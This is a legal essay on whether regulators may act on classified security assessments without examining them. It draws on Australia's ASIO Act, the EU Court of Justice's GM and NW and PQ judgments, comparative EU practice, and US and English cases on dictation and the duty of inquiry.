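# How Far Regulators May Rely on Classified or Non-Public Security Assessments

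## What a non-public security assessment is and who relies on it

A security assessment is a judgment by an intelligence, defence or technical body that a person, company or product poses a security risk. Governments act on such judgments when they refuse a visa, cancel a passport, revoke a firearms licence or bar a supplier from a telephone network. The assessment often stays secret. The official who signs the decision may be unable to publish it, and in some cases has seen only its conclusion. Judges and legislators have had to work out how far officials may rely on these assessments. Officials who receive confidential AI safety evaluations (tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, used to help judge whether it is dangerous) now face a similar problem.

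Four parties are involved. The assessing body writes the security assessment. The regulator is any public authority that takes the legally binding decision, such as a telecoms watchdog or a passport office. The affected party is the person or company whose rights or interests the decision restricts. A court or specialist tribunal reviews the decision if the affected party challenges it. Sometimes one ministry is both assessing body and regulator, as when it judges a supplier to be a risk and then bars it from contracts, so no separate authority decides whether to act on the assessment.

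### One decision from start to finish

Australia's Parliament set out all four roles in a single statute, the *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Act 1979* (described here as in force on 30 November 2024). The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the country's domestic intelligence agency, makes the assessments. They can inform decisions on visas, citizenship, passports, parole, firearms licences, telecommunications and critical infrastructure, but the Act excludes decisions on foreign takeovers from this scheme.

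A decision to cancel a passport can rely on a security assessment by ASIO. The process usually starts when another department asks ASIO for advice, according to the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis in *ASIO's security assessment function*, and the work ranges from a simple check of personal details to an in-depth investigation. ASIO may then report no concerns, issue a qualified assessment, or issue an adverse one. A qualified assessment contains information that could harm the person's interests but recommends no action. An adverse assessment recommends a step such as cancelling the passport, which ASIO cannot do itself.

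An adverse assessment reaches the regulator in writing, with a statement of grounds. Under section 37, that statement must contain all the information ASIO relied on, except what ASIO's head, the Director-General, thinks it would be contrary to security to include, so the regulator may not see everything ASIO relied on. The regulator then has 14 days to send the person a notice with a copy of the assessment. A minister may certify that disclosing some or all of the grounds would prejudice security, and the copy then omits them. The minister may also certify that withholding the notice is essential to the security of the nation, in which case the regulator need not tell the person that an assessment exists. The minister must reconsider this second kind of certificate at least every 12 months.

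A person who has received a notice can ask the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the assessment. Wherever the Tribunal's findings do not confirm the assessment, every agency concerned must treat the findings as replacing it. ASIO may issue a new assessment that contradicts the findings only if it relies on later events or on evidence that was unavailable at the review.

This check is strong on paper but has gaps. Only a person who has received a notice may apply, so a certificate that withholds the notice also keeps the case out of the Tribunal, unless the Attorney-General chooses to refer it there because of special circumstances. Section 36 also excludes from the scheme most assessments for visa decisions about people who are neither citizens nor permanent visa holders. In those cases, ASIO does not have to give the person a statement of grounds, the regulator does not have to give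 them notice, and they have no right to go to the Tribunal.

The Act also bars a federal agency from basing one of these decisions on an ASIO communication that falls short of a formal assessment, such as a telephone call. There are narrow exceptions, mostly for urgent and temporary measures. The rule matters because everything else in the scheme (the grounds, the notice, the review) depends on there being a document.

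### Why officials withhold an assessment

"Secret" covers several different reasons for withholding, and each reason gives a different answer to the question of who could safely read the material.

Classification is the most visible reason an assessment is kept non-public, but it explains the least. A classification marking restricts a document to people with the right clearance. Officials apply it because they fear some harm from disclosure, but the marking does not identify that harm. A classified file may well contain pages that would harm nobody if disclosed, such as press cuttings or facts that the affected party supplied. The Australian certificate can cover part of the statement of grounds and leave the rest open, which makes sense only if someone goes through the file and decides which parts to withhold.

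The marking often protects a source or a method. Australia defended its practice on this basis before the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears individual complaints against states, in a case brought by people held in detention after adverse assessments. Australia argued that giving them the classified details would put ASIO's sources at risk and erode the capabilities the agency relies on. The Australian Department of Home Affairs (2023), in a paper on the *ASIO Amendment Bill 2023*, made a related argument for secrecy about top-level security clearances, saying that sophisticated adversaries should not learn the policies, procedures and thresholds officials use to judge applicants. That argument applies even to a file with no informant in it, because anyone who knows where the threshold lies can try to stay just under it.

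Some assessments are kept commercially confidential to protect a business from its competitors. Others are withheld because publishing a vulnerability is dangerous. Anyone who reads a report on how to break into a router could use it to attack one until the manufacturer fixes the flaw, and a report on how to make an AI model drop its safeguards is dangerous in the same way.

Who should be kept from reading an assessment depends on why it is secret. A trade secret can be shown to its owner, so if the regulator's case against a company rests on the company's own source code, confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the file from rivals and the press, but not from the company. Disclosure is harder if the secret belongs to someone else, such as a competitor or the firm that ran the tests, though the company's outside lawyers could be allowed to read it under an undertaking not to pass it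 on. A manufacturer needs the details of a vulnerability in order to fix it, and once it is fixed, much of the reason for secrecy is gone. An informant's name is more difficult to disclose because the affected party may be the person from whom the informant needs protection, and that may still be true years later. The remaining option is a gist, which summarizes the essential grounds without the secret material, but even a gist can identify the informant if it describes a meeting that only three people attended.

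All of this concerns disclosure to the affected party or the public. Whether the regulator may see the material is a separate question. For example, the reason for keeping an informant's name from a suspect does not explain why the passport office must decide without knowing what the informant reported.

### Weight, inquiry and review

Arguments about secret assessments tend to conflate three questions: whether the regulator may give weight to the assessment, whether it must examine the material behind it, and who checks the result afterwards. A remark like "the courts defer to the security services" bears mainly on the third, though it can sound like an answer to all three.

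Regulators have a good deal of room in deciding how much weight to give another body's assessment. The Audit Commission, which used to grade English local councils, had a rule that a council could score no higher than "weak" overall if a separate inspectorate gave its social services zero stars. The rule lowered the London borough of Ealing from "good" to "weak". The trade magazine Community Care reported that a High Court judge struck the rule down because the commission had failed to "apply its own mind" and had downgraded Ealing automatically on the basis of another body's decision. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Audit Commission for England and Wales v Ealing London Borough Council* (2005). It found no unlawful delegation, since the inspectorate was a statutory body with the duty of assessing social services. An English regulator may therefore adopt a rule that lets another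 body's verdict settle part of its own decision. But Ealing knew about the rating that lowered its grade, so the case is a weak precedent for relying on an opinion that the affected party has never seen.

The rule against dictation limits a regulator's reliance on such assessments. A regulator that has discretion must exercise it and may not simply carry out another body's wishes. The classic American case is the US Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi, who admitted that he was deportable, had applied for a suspension of deportation. He alleged that, before the Board of Immigration Appeals ruled on his case, the Attorney General had sent its members a confidential list of a hundred "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, with Accardi's name on it. The regulations told the Board to use its own discretion, which the Court held to mean deciding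 "according to his own understanding and conscience". Accardi was therefore entitled to try to prove his claim. Four justices dissented, reasoning that the Attorney General's influence made no difference because he had appointed the Board's members and its decision was legally his. The justices disagreed over who held the power to decide, a question that must also be settled first whenever a regulator follows an agency's advice. Dictation is hard to prove when the main witnesses are the people accused of yielding to it. Accardi got his hearing, but the trial judge found that the Board had decided "free from any dictation or suggestion", and in 1955 the US Supreme Court let that finding stand.

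Even when a regulator may give an assessment great weight, it may still have to inquire into the facts behind it. English law imposes a duty of inquiry, which requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to learn the facts it needs for the decision. The High Court of England and Wales set out the limits of this duty in *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd v The Secretary of State for Justice & Others* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III. The regulator decides how to inquire and how thoroughly. A court may not intervene merely because it would have preferred more inquiry, but only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. This standard is lenient, although *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, an academic article on the duty, notes that the duty's intensity varies with context and that claimants have won on this ground in cases about planning,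 homelessness, asylum housing and tax.

Two of the High Court's principles matter especially for secret material. The wider the regulator's discretion, the more important it is that the regulator has everything relevant. The duty to consult outside bodies with particular knowledge comes from the regulator's need to reach a rational conclusion, not from fairness to the applicant. If that is right, a good reason for keeping evidence from the affected party does not excuse the regulator from informing itself. European Union law goes further for asylum. The Court of Justice's *Press Release No 161/22* (2022) explains that the court's *GM* judgment bars authorities from systematically basing decisions on a security body's opinion when it states a conclusion without the facts or reasoning behind it.

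Later review of a decision depends on what the affected party knows. The right to be heard lets that party answer the case before the regulator decides, and the duty to give reasons requires the regulator to explain its decision. Article 41 of the European Union's *Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2012) requires the Union's own institutions to respect both, and to give people access to their files, subject to "legitimate interests of confidentiality and of professional and business secrecy". National authorities must comply with the Charter only when they implement EU law, according to the European Commission's *Know your rights*. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, the High Court of England and Wales quoted the common-law principle that fairness will very often require telling people the gist of the case against them, because they usually cannot make worthwhile representations without knowing what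 counts against them.

"Very often" leaves room for exceptions, and some courts have made large ones. In *Jay v. Boyd* (1956), the US Supreme Court upheld a regulation that let officials consider confidential information without showing it to the person applying for suspension of deportation. The Court reasoned that suspension was a matter of grace, like probation or parole, so applicants had no right to a hearing with full disclosure. Together with *Accardi*, which also concerned suspension of deportation, the case means that officials had to make up their own minds but could do so on evidence the applicant never saw.

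Deference is the weight a court gives to an official's judgment instead of forming its own. It differs from the regulator's reliance on the assessing body, but the two can combine. If the regulator relies on the agency because the agency is expert, and the court defers to the regulator because security is the regulator's business, nobody outside the agency may have weighed the evidence. The right to an effective remedy is meant to prevent this. It entitles a person who claims a breach of rights to have the claim examined by an independent body that can remedy any breach. Some countries try to uphold this right through closed material procedures, which are hearings in which the court sees evidence withheld from one party.

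How useful a remedy is depends on which questions the reviewing body can decide. Australia told the UN Human Rights Committee that the lawfulness of decisions under the ASIO Act is open to judicial review. Lawfulness is a narrower question than the one the Tribunal answers, because an agency can follow every rule and still be wrong about the person.

### The case for reliance and the case for testing

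Most regulators could not do the assessing body's work. A passport officer cannot tell whether a phrase in an intercepted message is a code or a joke, but an analyst who has read a thousand such messages may be able to. According to Community Care, the Audit Commission argued in the Ealing litigation that its job would become "unworkable" if it could not rely on the inspectorate's ratings, even though those ratings concerned social services, where any competent official could have followed the reasoning. Some decisions also cannot wait. An Australian Act allows an agency to cut off someone's access to secret information on a preliminary warning from ASIO, before any formal assessment exists, and it is hard to see how a sensible system could do without that power. Ordinary assessments can take longer, and the same Act has a procedure for reporting those that ASIO has not finished after 12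 months. Each additional reader of a secret file also adds some risk for the people named in it, who may stop talking if they expect their words to circulate.

Secret assessments need testing partly because agencies make ordinary mistakes. They confuse two people with the same name, mistranslate a message, or miss an innocent explanation for a suspicious journey. The affected party is the person most likely to spot such a mistake, but secrecy excludes them from the process. Bias is harder to see from inside an agency, because analysts whose job is to find threats will read ambiguous facts as signs of one. Agencies also have a motive to be too cautious, since an agency that clears someone who later plants a bomb will face an inquiry, while one that wrongly blocks a hundred harmless people will mostly hear nothing about it. A ministry may also have a quarrel with the company it is assessing.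 These problems don't show that secret assessments are usually wrong, but they do mean that errors will tend to last, because the people who could correct them have no chance to object.

Defenders of relying on these assessments can point to checks outside the courtroom. The Australian Department of Home Affairs cites the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, a watchdog with powers akin to those of a Royal Commission, who reviews whether ASIO acts legally and with propriety. This review is a serious safeguard against abuse, but less obviously one against honest mistakes, since ASIO can act lawfully and properly and still have a file on the wrong person. Defenders can also argue that a judge is no better at reading intercepts than a passport officer. That is true, but it supports giving the judge expert help as much as it supports keeping the judge out.

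The two cases conflict most over disclosure to the affected party, because showing that party the evidence could get an informant killed. They conflict much less over disclosure to the regulator, because letting one cleared official read the grounds adds one reader, usually a government employee under the same secrecy laws as the analyst who wrote them. The need to protect sources is therefore a strong reason to limit the affected party's right to be heard but a fairly weak one to excuse the regulator from its duty of inquiry.

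## The duty to examine a security agency's opinion in European Union law

When a Hungarian security agency reported that a refugee was dangerous, the asylum authority had to accept that conclusion without examining it or seeing the facts behind it. In *Orszagos Idegenrendeszeti Főigazgatosag and Others* (2022), usually called *GM*, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, found this system unlawful. Part of the Court's reasoning applies only to asylum, and part applies to any national authority that carries out EU law. How much *GM* means for other regulators depends on which part the Court's conclusion rested on.

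### The Hungarian rule and GM's case

Hungary's National Directorate-General for Aliens Policing decides who receives or loses asylum. It consults specialist bodies on national security, chiefly the Constitutional Protection Office (a domestic security service) and the Counter-terrorism Centre. Section 57 of the 2007 asylum law barred the Directorate-General from departing from their reports on matters outside its own competence, including national security.

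GM, a national of a non-EU country, received a prison sentence in 2002 for drug trafficking. He applied for asylum from prison in 2005, held a Hungarian status called "accepted person" until 2010, and then applied again. The Budapest High Court granted him refugee status in June 2012. In July 2019 the Directorate-General withdrew it and refused him subsidiary protection, the EU status for people who do not qualify as refugees but would face serious harm if sent home. It relied on an opinion in which the two security bodies concluded that GM's presence endangered national security, without giving the Directorate-General any facts or reasoning. The Directorate-General still applied the principle of non-refoulement, which forbids sending people back to persecution, and so accepted that Hungary could not return him.

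GM challenged the decision in the Budapest High Court. The judge could read the classified file, but the authority that made the decision could explain it only by citing the opinion. GM could ask the security bodies for permission to see the data about himself, but even with permission he could not have used the data in the proceedings.

The Budapest court put five questions to the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. Two questions concerned GM's right to know at least the essence of the secret grounds. Another two concerned whether a state may tie its asylum authority to an unreasoned opinion, so that a security agency in effect decides the case outside the asylum rules. The remaining question was whether Hungary could hold the drug conviction against him even though the authorities already knew of it when he became a refugee. The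 Court sided with the state on this question, holding that a known conviction can still exclude someone from subsidiary protection, provided the authority first investigates the circumstances of the individual case.

### Why the asylum authority must judge for itself

The Court based its answer about the binding opinion almost entirely on two directives, which are EU laws that each member state must put into its own law. The Asylum Procedures Directive (2013/32) governs how states examine asylum claims, and the Qualification Directive (2011/95) defines who qualifies for protection.

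The Procedures Directive requires each state to designate a "determining authority" with enough competent, trained staff to examine claims. It also lists the few tasks a state may give to another body, such as working out which member state should handle a claim. The list is exhaustive and does not include examining a claim or withdrawing protection.

Hungary replied that the directives covered only a person's need for protection, which left the security question to the agencies. The Court rejected this because the Qualification Directive defines a refugee as someone who both needs protection and does not fall under a ground for exclusion. Whether the person is dangerous is therefore part of the asylum decision. The directive allows a state to revoke refugee status if there are "reasonable grounds" for regarding the person as a danger to its security, and excludes people from subsidiary protection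 if there are "serious reasons" for considering them such a danger. Both tests require the authority to assess the specific facts of each case.

The Procedures Directive also obliges the authority to state its reasons, in fact and in law, when it refuses or withdraws protection. An official who has not seen the facts cannot give factual reasons. The Court concluded from this duty and the authority's assigned role that the authority may not simply give effect to another body's binding decision, but must have all the relevant information and make its own assessment.

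A further argument was that the authority must be free to decide whether a danger justifies revoking refugee status, because the Qualification Directive says that states "may" revoke it on security grounds. This argument is weaker for subsidiary protection, because the directive says that a dangerous person "is excluded" from it. In dealing with GM's conviction, the Court read those words as leaving no discretion once the authority has found a serious crime. On that reading, the authority must still judge whether the facts show a danger, but cannot overlook one it finds.

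Hungary's last defence was that the EU treaties leave internal security to the member states. The Court answered that a state cannot set aside EU law merely by invoking that responsibility, and noted that Hungary had made only general observations. This leaves a little room for a government that can show a specific need to restrict its asylum authority's role, but it is hard to imagine what would justify withholding even the factual basis of the security agency's opinion from that authority.

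The Court of Justice of the European Union left the security services a substantial role. They may send information to the asylum authority on their own initiative or at its request, and some of that information may stay confidential. But the authority must be free to assess the scope of the information and its relevance to the decision. It cannot be required to rely on an unreasoned opinion "the factual basis of which has not been disclosed to that authority".

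The *GM* judgment expressly prohibits only laws that oblige an authority to follow an unreasoned opinion. But an authority that was free to reject such opinions and always followed them would still breach its duty to have the relevant information and make its own assessment. A state therefore could not comply with *GM* by repealing the obligation if its authorities continued to follow every opinion.

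The Court relied more on general principles when it ruled on GM's own access to the file. Although Article 41 of the Charter binds only the Union's own institutions, the Court treats it as reflecting a general principle of good administration that member states must also respect when they implement EU law. From that principle and the right to an effective remedy in Article 47, the Court derived GM's right to know the substance of the case against him, which a later section examines. In its formal answer on the binding opinion, the Court cited only articles of the two directives and mentioned neither principle. Read alone, that part of *GM* binds only asylum authorities.

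The Court explained that people must be able to comment on the evidence partly so that the authority can decide "in full knowledge of the facts", since they may correct a mistake or supply a missing circumstance. This right would have little point if the authority had to follow the agency regardless of the comments. That suggests a duty to examine the agency's opinion wherever EU law gives a right to be heard, but the Court did not go that far in 2022.

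### Extending the rule to residence rights

In *NW (Informations classifiees)* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the rule in two joined cases from Szeged, Hungary, to which no asylum directive applied. NW, a non-EU national, had married a Hungarian in 2004 and was raising a Hungarian child with her. On 12 January 2021 the Constitutional Protection Office issued an opinion, without giving reasons, that his residence was contrary to Hungary's national security interests. Ten days later the immigration police withdrew his permanent residence card and ordered him to leave. PQ had come to Hungary in 2005 as a professional footballer and was the main carer of his two Hungarian children. He was refused a settlement permit after a similar opinion. The Interior Minister confirmed both opinions. The Directorate-General then upheld both decisions, saying that it could not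 depart from the opinions and had to act without considering the men's personal circumstances.

Before the Court could rule on the duty to examine the opinions, it had to find that EU law applied. Hungary argued that it did not, and was partly right, because the EU directive on long-term residents did not cover NW, who held his card under a separate Hungarian law. The Court relied instead on Article 20 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which creates EU citizenship. Under its earlier case law, a non-EU parent has a right to stay if sending the parent away would in practice force a dependent EU citizen, usually a child, to leave the Union altogether.

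A state may refuse that right to someone who poses a "real, immediate and sufficiently serious threat", but only after assessing all the relevant circumstances, including proportionality, fundamental rights and the best interests of the children. The Court also reasoned that, under Article 47, people must be able to learn the reasons for a decision, because otherwise they cannot challenge it effectively and a court cannot review it properly. The Court concluded from these two requirements that a residence authority may not simply carry out another body's unreasoned decision if that body has not made the required assessment. It cited *GM* "by analogy" because the directives it had relied on in 2022 did not apply.

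The rule for residence cases is looser than the one for asylum, because EU law does not say which national authority must assess a residence case. A state may therefore let its security service issue a binding opinion, as long as the service gives reasons and first weighs all the circumstances, including the family's. The same arrangement would be unlawful in an asylum case, because the directive reserves the assessment to the determining authority. For regulators outside asylum, *NW and PQ* is the better guide. It requires some authority to make a reasoned, individual assessment before the state restricts an EU right, and the regulator must do so if the agency has not.

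The judgment also imposes a separate duty of inquiry. Applicants must normally supply evidence that a child depends on them. But an authority that knows of family ties with an EU citizen must check for dependency, gathering information itself if necessary, even when the applicant has never mentioned Article 20. English law, as the Richard III case showed, lets the regulator decide how far to inquire, within reason, whereas here the Court named a fact that the authority must establish.

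Neither judgment helps a person whose case falls wholly under national law. Nor do the judgments settle how a security opinion about a company, rather than a parent or a refugee, must be treated, a question raised by *Elisa Eesti*, an Estonian dispute over telecoms equipment. The reasoning should carry over wherever EU law allows a state to restrict a right only after a proportionality assessment. But how closely the opinion must be examined may differ, since the Court in *NW and PQ* was protecting children from having to leave the Union.

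PQ's case came back in 2026. After refusing his permit, the immigration police had ordered him to leave and banned him from returning for ten years, on a proposal from the same Constitutional Protection Office. In the judgment, known as *Bukla*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the rules for residence permits also apply to return decisions, according to its press release *EU citizenship* (2026). A state cannot require its authorities to expel an EU citizen's family member solely on the basis of a binding, unreasoned opinion. The authorities must be able to examine the individual circumstances and the proportionality of their decision. A public prosecutor could read the confidential information and intervene in PQ's interests, but had no authority to disclose it to him. The Court considered this safeguard insufficient.

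### Hungarian law and practice since *GM*

Hungary changed little in response, at least until early 2025. *Striking a Balance* (Csatlós, 2025), a study of the Hungarian rules by an administrative lawyer at the University of Szeged, found that the asylum provisions on the content of decisions had not changed. The asylum authority still had to leave classified data out of its decision and refer to it without describing it. At the end of 2023 Parliament replaced the general law on non-EU nationals, but the new act essentially kept the old text on decisions. Csatlós objects that the deciding authority cannot know or evaluate the facts. She considers Hungary's long-established practice of asking specialist bodies for opinions compatible with EU law in itself.

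The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, shifted part of the examination to judges. In 2023 it confirmed that courts must read the classified documents and check whether the facts in them are enough to support the measure, but may not overrule a reasonable and logical official conclusion drawn from suitable data. This review is useful, but it comes after the person has lost the permit or status, and the official who made the decision still knows less than the judge reviewing it. In *GM* the Court of Justice had already held that a judge's access to the file cannot replace the person's own access, partly because the judge's access plays no role while the authority is making its decision.

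The Kúria confined *GM* more openly on the person's access to classified data. It treated requests for access as a separate procedure with its own rules, for which *GM* gives no guidance. This view has some merit, because EU law does not regulate such requests as a procedure of their own. In practice, though, people ask to see the data to fight an expulsion or a loss of asylum. Such requests rarely succeed. Csatlós cites figures that the security bodies gave to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, showing that these bodies granted no access in the periods it asked about between 2019 and 2021.

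### The practice in other member states

The Hungarian Helsinki Committee also published the widest comparison of how member states handle these cases, Juhász's *The Right to Know* (2024). National experts in 25 of the 27 EU states answered the same ten questions about law and court practice in asylum, residence, expulsion and related cases; the project found no researcher for Denmark or Italy. Juhász grouped the countries by how much of the grounds a foreign national learns from the decision. She closed the draft in February 2024, two months before *NW and PQ*.

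Juhász concluded that 12 of the 25 states did not meet the European standard for administrative decisions, six met it inconsistently, and seven met it fully. In nine of the 12, the authority issues a decision without proper reasons and relies on a security agency's opinion, which is usually unreasoned too. The study mainly examined what the foreign national learns, and the answers for these nine states differ considerably on what the authority learns.

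| State | What the immigration or asylum authority can see | What it does with the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Generally the agency's conclusion, without evidence | Courts disagree on whether the opinion binds it |
| Croatia | May consult the classified data | Follows the agency's unreasoned opinion |
| Finland | May obtain the information it needs | Not bound by law, but may base its decision on the opinion |
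| Greece | Receives classified documents | Often does not name the body that sent them |
| Hungary | The conclusion only | Bound by it |
| Latvia | As much of the report as the agency provides | Relies on statements that are generally thin on reasons |
| Lithuania | The classified data | Cites the document without disclosing its substance |
| Poland | The points the agencies pick out, without the evidence | Gives a short statement that a threat exists |
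| Slovakia | The conclusion only | Bound by it |

The situation in Hungary and Slovakia is almost exactly that in *GM*, and Bulgaria's is close. A Lithuanian official, by contrast, can read the file and form a view. Applicants there complain that the official does not tell them the substance, which calls for a different remedy. Requiring the official to examine the evidence would change little for applicants who still could not answer it. In Hungary, officials need to see the evidence before they can tell anyone about it.

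The duty can fail even when judges enforce it, as it did in Slovakia, where the courts placed it on the immigration or asylum authority but only the intelligence service could supply the reasons. In December 2018 the Slovak Constitutional Court held that the person must always learn the essence of the reasons. Most regional courts then began to quash decisions that lacked them and send the cases back. Each time, the authority issued the same decision again, explaining that the Slovak Intelligence Service had refused to supply a summary or to let the authority include one. Some judges eventually upheld the repeated decisions, reasoning that the authorities had no power to force the intelligence service to justify itself. The Constitutional Court struck down part of the asylum law in March 2023, but Parliament's amendment did not change the law in substance.

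When Juhász wrote, Bulgaria's courts were divided over whether a security agency's opinion binds the refugee agency. In April 2023 the Administrative Court in Sofia relied on *GM* to rule that the refugee agency must assess the evidence itself and may not act mechanically on a letter from the security agency. That judgment was under appeal in early 2024, and some other courts considered the refugee agency bound by the opinion. Finland's highest administrative court took a different approach in 2007. A lower court had sent a case back because the immigration authority had not said why the applicant was a security risk. The higher court ruled that the lower court should instead have obtained the classified material and assessed the grounds itself.

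The Netherlands is one of the seven states that Juhász rated as fully compliant. Dutch authorities must tell applicants the substance of the reasons for a decision, and in practice they do. If the authorities withhold classified material, the court may read the full file only with the applicant's consent. Applicants therefore face a difficult choice between letting the judge consider evidence they cannot answer and having the case decided on only part of the evidence. Since applicants can refuse consent, the state cannot count on secret material to defend a weak decision in court, which gives the minister good reason to examine an intelligence report closely before relying on it.

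The survey needs careful reading because the Committee is an advocacy organisation that campaigns on this subject. Its classification of states as compliant or non-compliant is a legal opinion, based partly on rulings whose scope is open to argument. Juhász also wrote the Hungarian country research, and the Committee disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of the national experts' contributions. Some of the country findings rest on little evidence. Portugal, for example, is among the 12 because of a single asylum case in which nobody, including the judge, had asked for the classified data.

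However, anyone can check the survey's descriptions of statutes and published judgments, and its account of Hungary matches the one the Court of Justice of the European Union took from the Hungarian courts. The survey is therefore good evidence that such rules exist well beyond Hungary. It does not show how often authorities use them, let alone how often the security agencies were wrong, since the researchers could not see the secret files either.

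### Whether a civilian authority can judge intelligence

Governments can reply that asylum officials should not second-guess a security service. An official without an analyst's training may do harm by discounting a sound warning. If officials will almost always defer to the service, the duty to examine adds delay and exposes secrets to more people for little gain.

This objection loses much of its force because the Court of Justice of the European Union asked asylum officials to judge the scope and relevance of the information, not to redo the analysis. Judging scope and relevance often requires no intelligence training. If an agency reports that a refugee met a particular extremist three times in 2009, it is mostly for the agency to determine whether the meetings took place, but whether three meetings ten years ago give "reasonable grounds" for regarding the refugee as a present danger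 is a legal question of a kind the asylum authority regularly answers. In PQ's case the official would also have had to weigh the danger against the interests of two children, and a security service has no special skill in that.

The Procedures Directive also requires asylum staff to have proper training and lets them consult outside experts on particular issues. The Court regarded examination by a specialised body as a vital stage of the asylum procedure. A security agency whose binding opinion decides the whole case has expertise in threats but may have none in asylum law.

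Hungarian practice also weakens the objection. The Kúria expects judges to read the classified file and decide whether the facts support the agency's conclusion, and judges are no more trained in intelligence than asylum officials are. If judges can do this, so can cleared officials before they make the decision. Lithuania, Croatia and Finland let the authority see classified information, which suggests that access is workable, although the survey does not show how carefully officials there use it.

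Officials can spot some errors in a security agency's opinion without intelligence expertise. An official with the file can notice that the date of birth belongs to someone else, or that the "new" threat is an old conviction that the authorities already knew about. The opinion's conclusion may also go further than the facts support. When an official finds such a problem, the sensible next step is to ask the agency for an explanation. If the opinion gives no reasons, the official has nothing to compare with what the authority already knows, so even an obvious mistake would go unnoticed.

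The duty to examine an agency's opinion has limits. An asylum official will probably not detect an informant who is lying, or a service that selects only the damaging reports. Officials also have little to gain from overruling a warning and much to lose if it proves right, so most of them will agree with the agency most of the time. An outside observer will find it hard to tell whether an official examined the opinion carefully or agreed automatically. Written reasons help somewhat, because a reviewing court can see which facts the official relied on and whether they support the result.

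An agency may refuse to give its reasons even to the authority. Under *GM*, the authority cannot then rely on the agency's conclusion alone, so the refugee keeps the status unless the authority has other evidence. The risk is that the agency is right but cannot explain itself without exposing a source. The Court accepted this risk for asylum, and also for residence rights unless the agency itself makes a reasoned assessment.

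## When regulators may adopt a security agency's advice

Hungary's asylum office lost in *GM* because the law required it to follow an opinion without seeing the facts behind it. Most regulators that act on security advice work in other fields, such as licensing telephone networks, pilots and broadcasters, and the affected party is often a company. Few statutes specify how closely these regulators must examine the advice, so courts start with general rules on how far one public body may rely on another. Those rules mostly come from disputes unrelated to security.

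### The general rule in the United States

A United States court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored important evidence or gave no rational explanation. An agency that relies on another agency's opinion can fail this test, and many of the leading cases concern wildlife. As the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Shafer & Freeman Lakes v. FERC* (2021), a federal agency must ensure that a project is unlikely to jeopardize an endangered species before licensing it. If the project might affect one, the agency must consult one of two expert wildlife services.

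The same court had set the limits of this reliance in Judge Brown's (2006) opinion in *City of Tacoma v. FERC*, a challenge to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC) licence for a city's hydroelectric project. As Midpage's case-law page *Ergon-W. Va., Inc. v. U.S. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2018) summarises it, the licensing agency cannot "blindly adopt" the expert agency's report. The licensing agency remains responsible for complying with the Endangered Species Act. But when someone challenges the licence, the court decides whether the agency's reliance was arbitrary, which is a narrower question than whether the expert was right. An agency can therefore act lawfully on a report that later proves mistaken, provided that nothing in the report or the other evidence should have made it doubt the report.

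FERC failed this test in the D.C. Circuit's *American Rivers v. FERC* (2018). It had licensed power generation on a river after concluding that the project would have no substantial effect on the river's ecology or endangered species, but it left out decades of earlier damage from power generation and the continuing effects of that damage. The court found FERC's review "unreasoned" and cancelled the licence. FERC's reliance on an expert biological opinion did not help it, because the court found that opinion unreasoned too.

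The same problem arose in *Ergon-West Virginia v. EPA*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires refineries to put a share of their production into renewable fuels. Judge Agee recounted in *Ergon-W. Va., Inc. v. U.S. Envtl. Prot. Agency* that Ergon was exempt as a small refinery until 2011 and that the EPA then refused to extend the exemption. The Department of Energy had given the EPA a recommendation on whether the rules caused Ergon disproportionate economic hardship. In 2018 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, set the refusal aside. It held that the EPA had relied "to an unexplained and unknown degree" on a "facially-deficient" recommendation and had ignored specific evidence, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Ergon-West Virginia, Inc. v. EPA*.

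"Facially deficient" means that a careful reader could have seen the flaw without being an energy economist. "Unexplained and unknown" means that the EPA had not said how much weight it gave the recommendation, so a court could not tell whether the refusal would stand without it. This second fault is common in decisions that rest on security advice, where a regulator may say only that it "took into account" an agency's view.

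The EPA refused Ergon again after the first ruling. In *Ergon-West Virginia, Inc. v. EPA*, the Fourth Circuit found that the agency had "largely cured" the earlier problems, but it set the new decision aside too because Ergon's evidence undermined one aspect of it. A company that wins this kind of case can make the regulator reconsider and explain its decision, but it may still get the same answer.

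The rule against relying on a visibly flawed opinion misses opinions that give no reasons, because any flaws in them are hidden. The D.C. Circuit partly closed this gap in *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC* (2021), which vLex lists as citing *Ergon-West Virginia, Inc. v. EPA*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, had declined to revisit its 1996 limits on radiation from mobile phones and other transmitters, pointing to statements by the Food and Drug Administration that the evidence did not call for a change. Campaigners had submitted studies suggesting harms other than cancer. The majority held that the FCC could not answer those studies by citing another agency's bare conclusions, and sent the matter back for an explanation. One judge dissented in part because she thought the FCC was entitled to trust the government's health experts.

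The dissent's argument is close to the one governments make about intelligence. The majority's reply depended on the studies, which raised specific points for the FCC to answer. A company accused on secret grounds rarely has such evidence to offer.

### English law on borrowed judgments

The English duty of inquiry, which the Richard III case applied, comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976). A newly elected council had dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selective schools, and the Education Secretary ordered it to carry out the plan, saying it was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords, then the highest court, sided with the council. Lord Diplock's test requires a decision-maker to ask the right question as well as to inquire. Under this test, a regulator may trust a security agency's advice, but must know enough to tell whether the agency has answered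 the statutory question. For example, an agency may report that a company has links to a foreign government when the regulator must decide whether the company's equipment endangers a network.

*Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970) is the English counterpart of *Accardi* on dictation. A company wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The Housing Minister, who decided its planning appeal, refused permission because his policy was not to release such land unless the Agriculture Minister dropped his objection. The High Court quashed the refusal. The Housing Minister could give the objection great weight, but his policy had turned it into a veto over a decision that Parliament had given to him.

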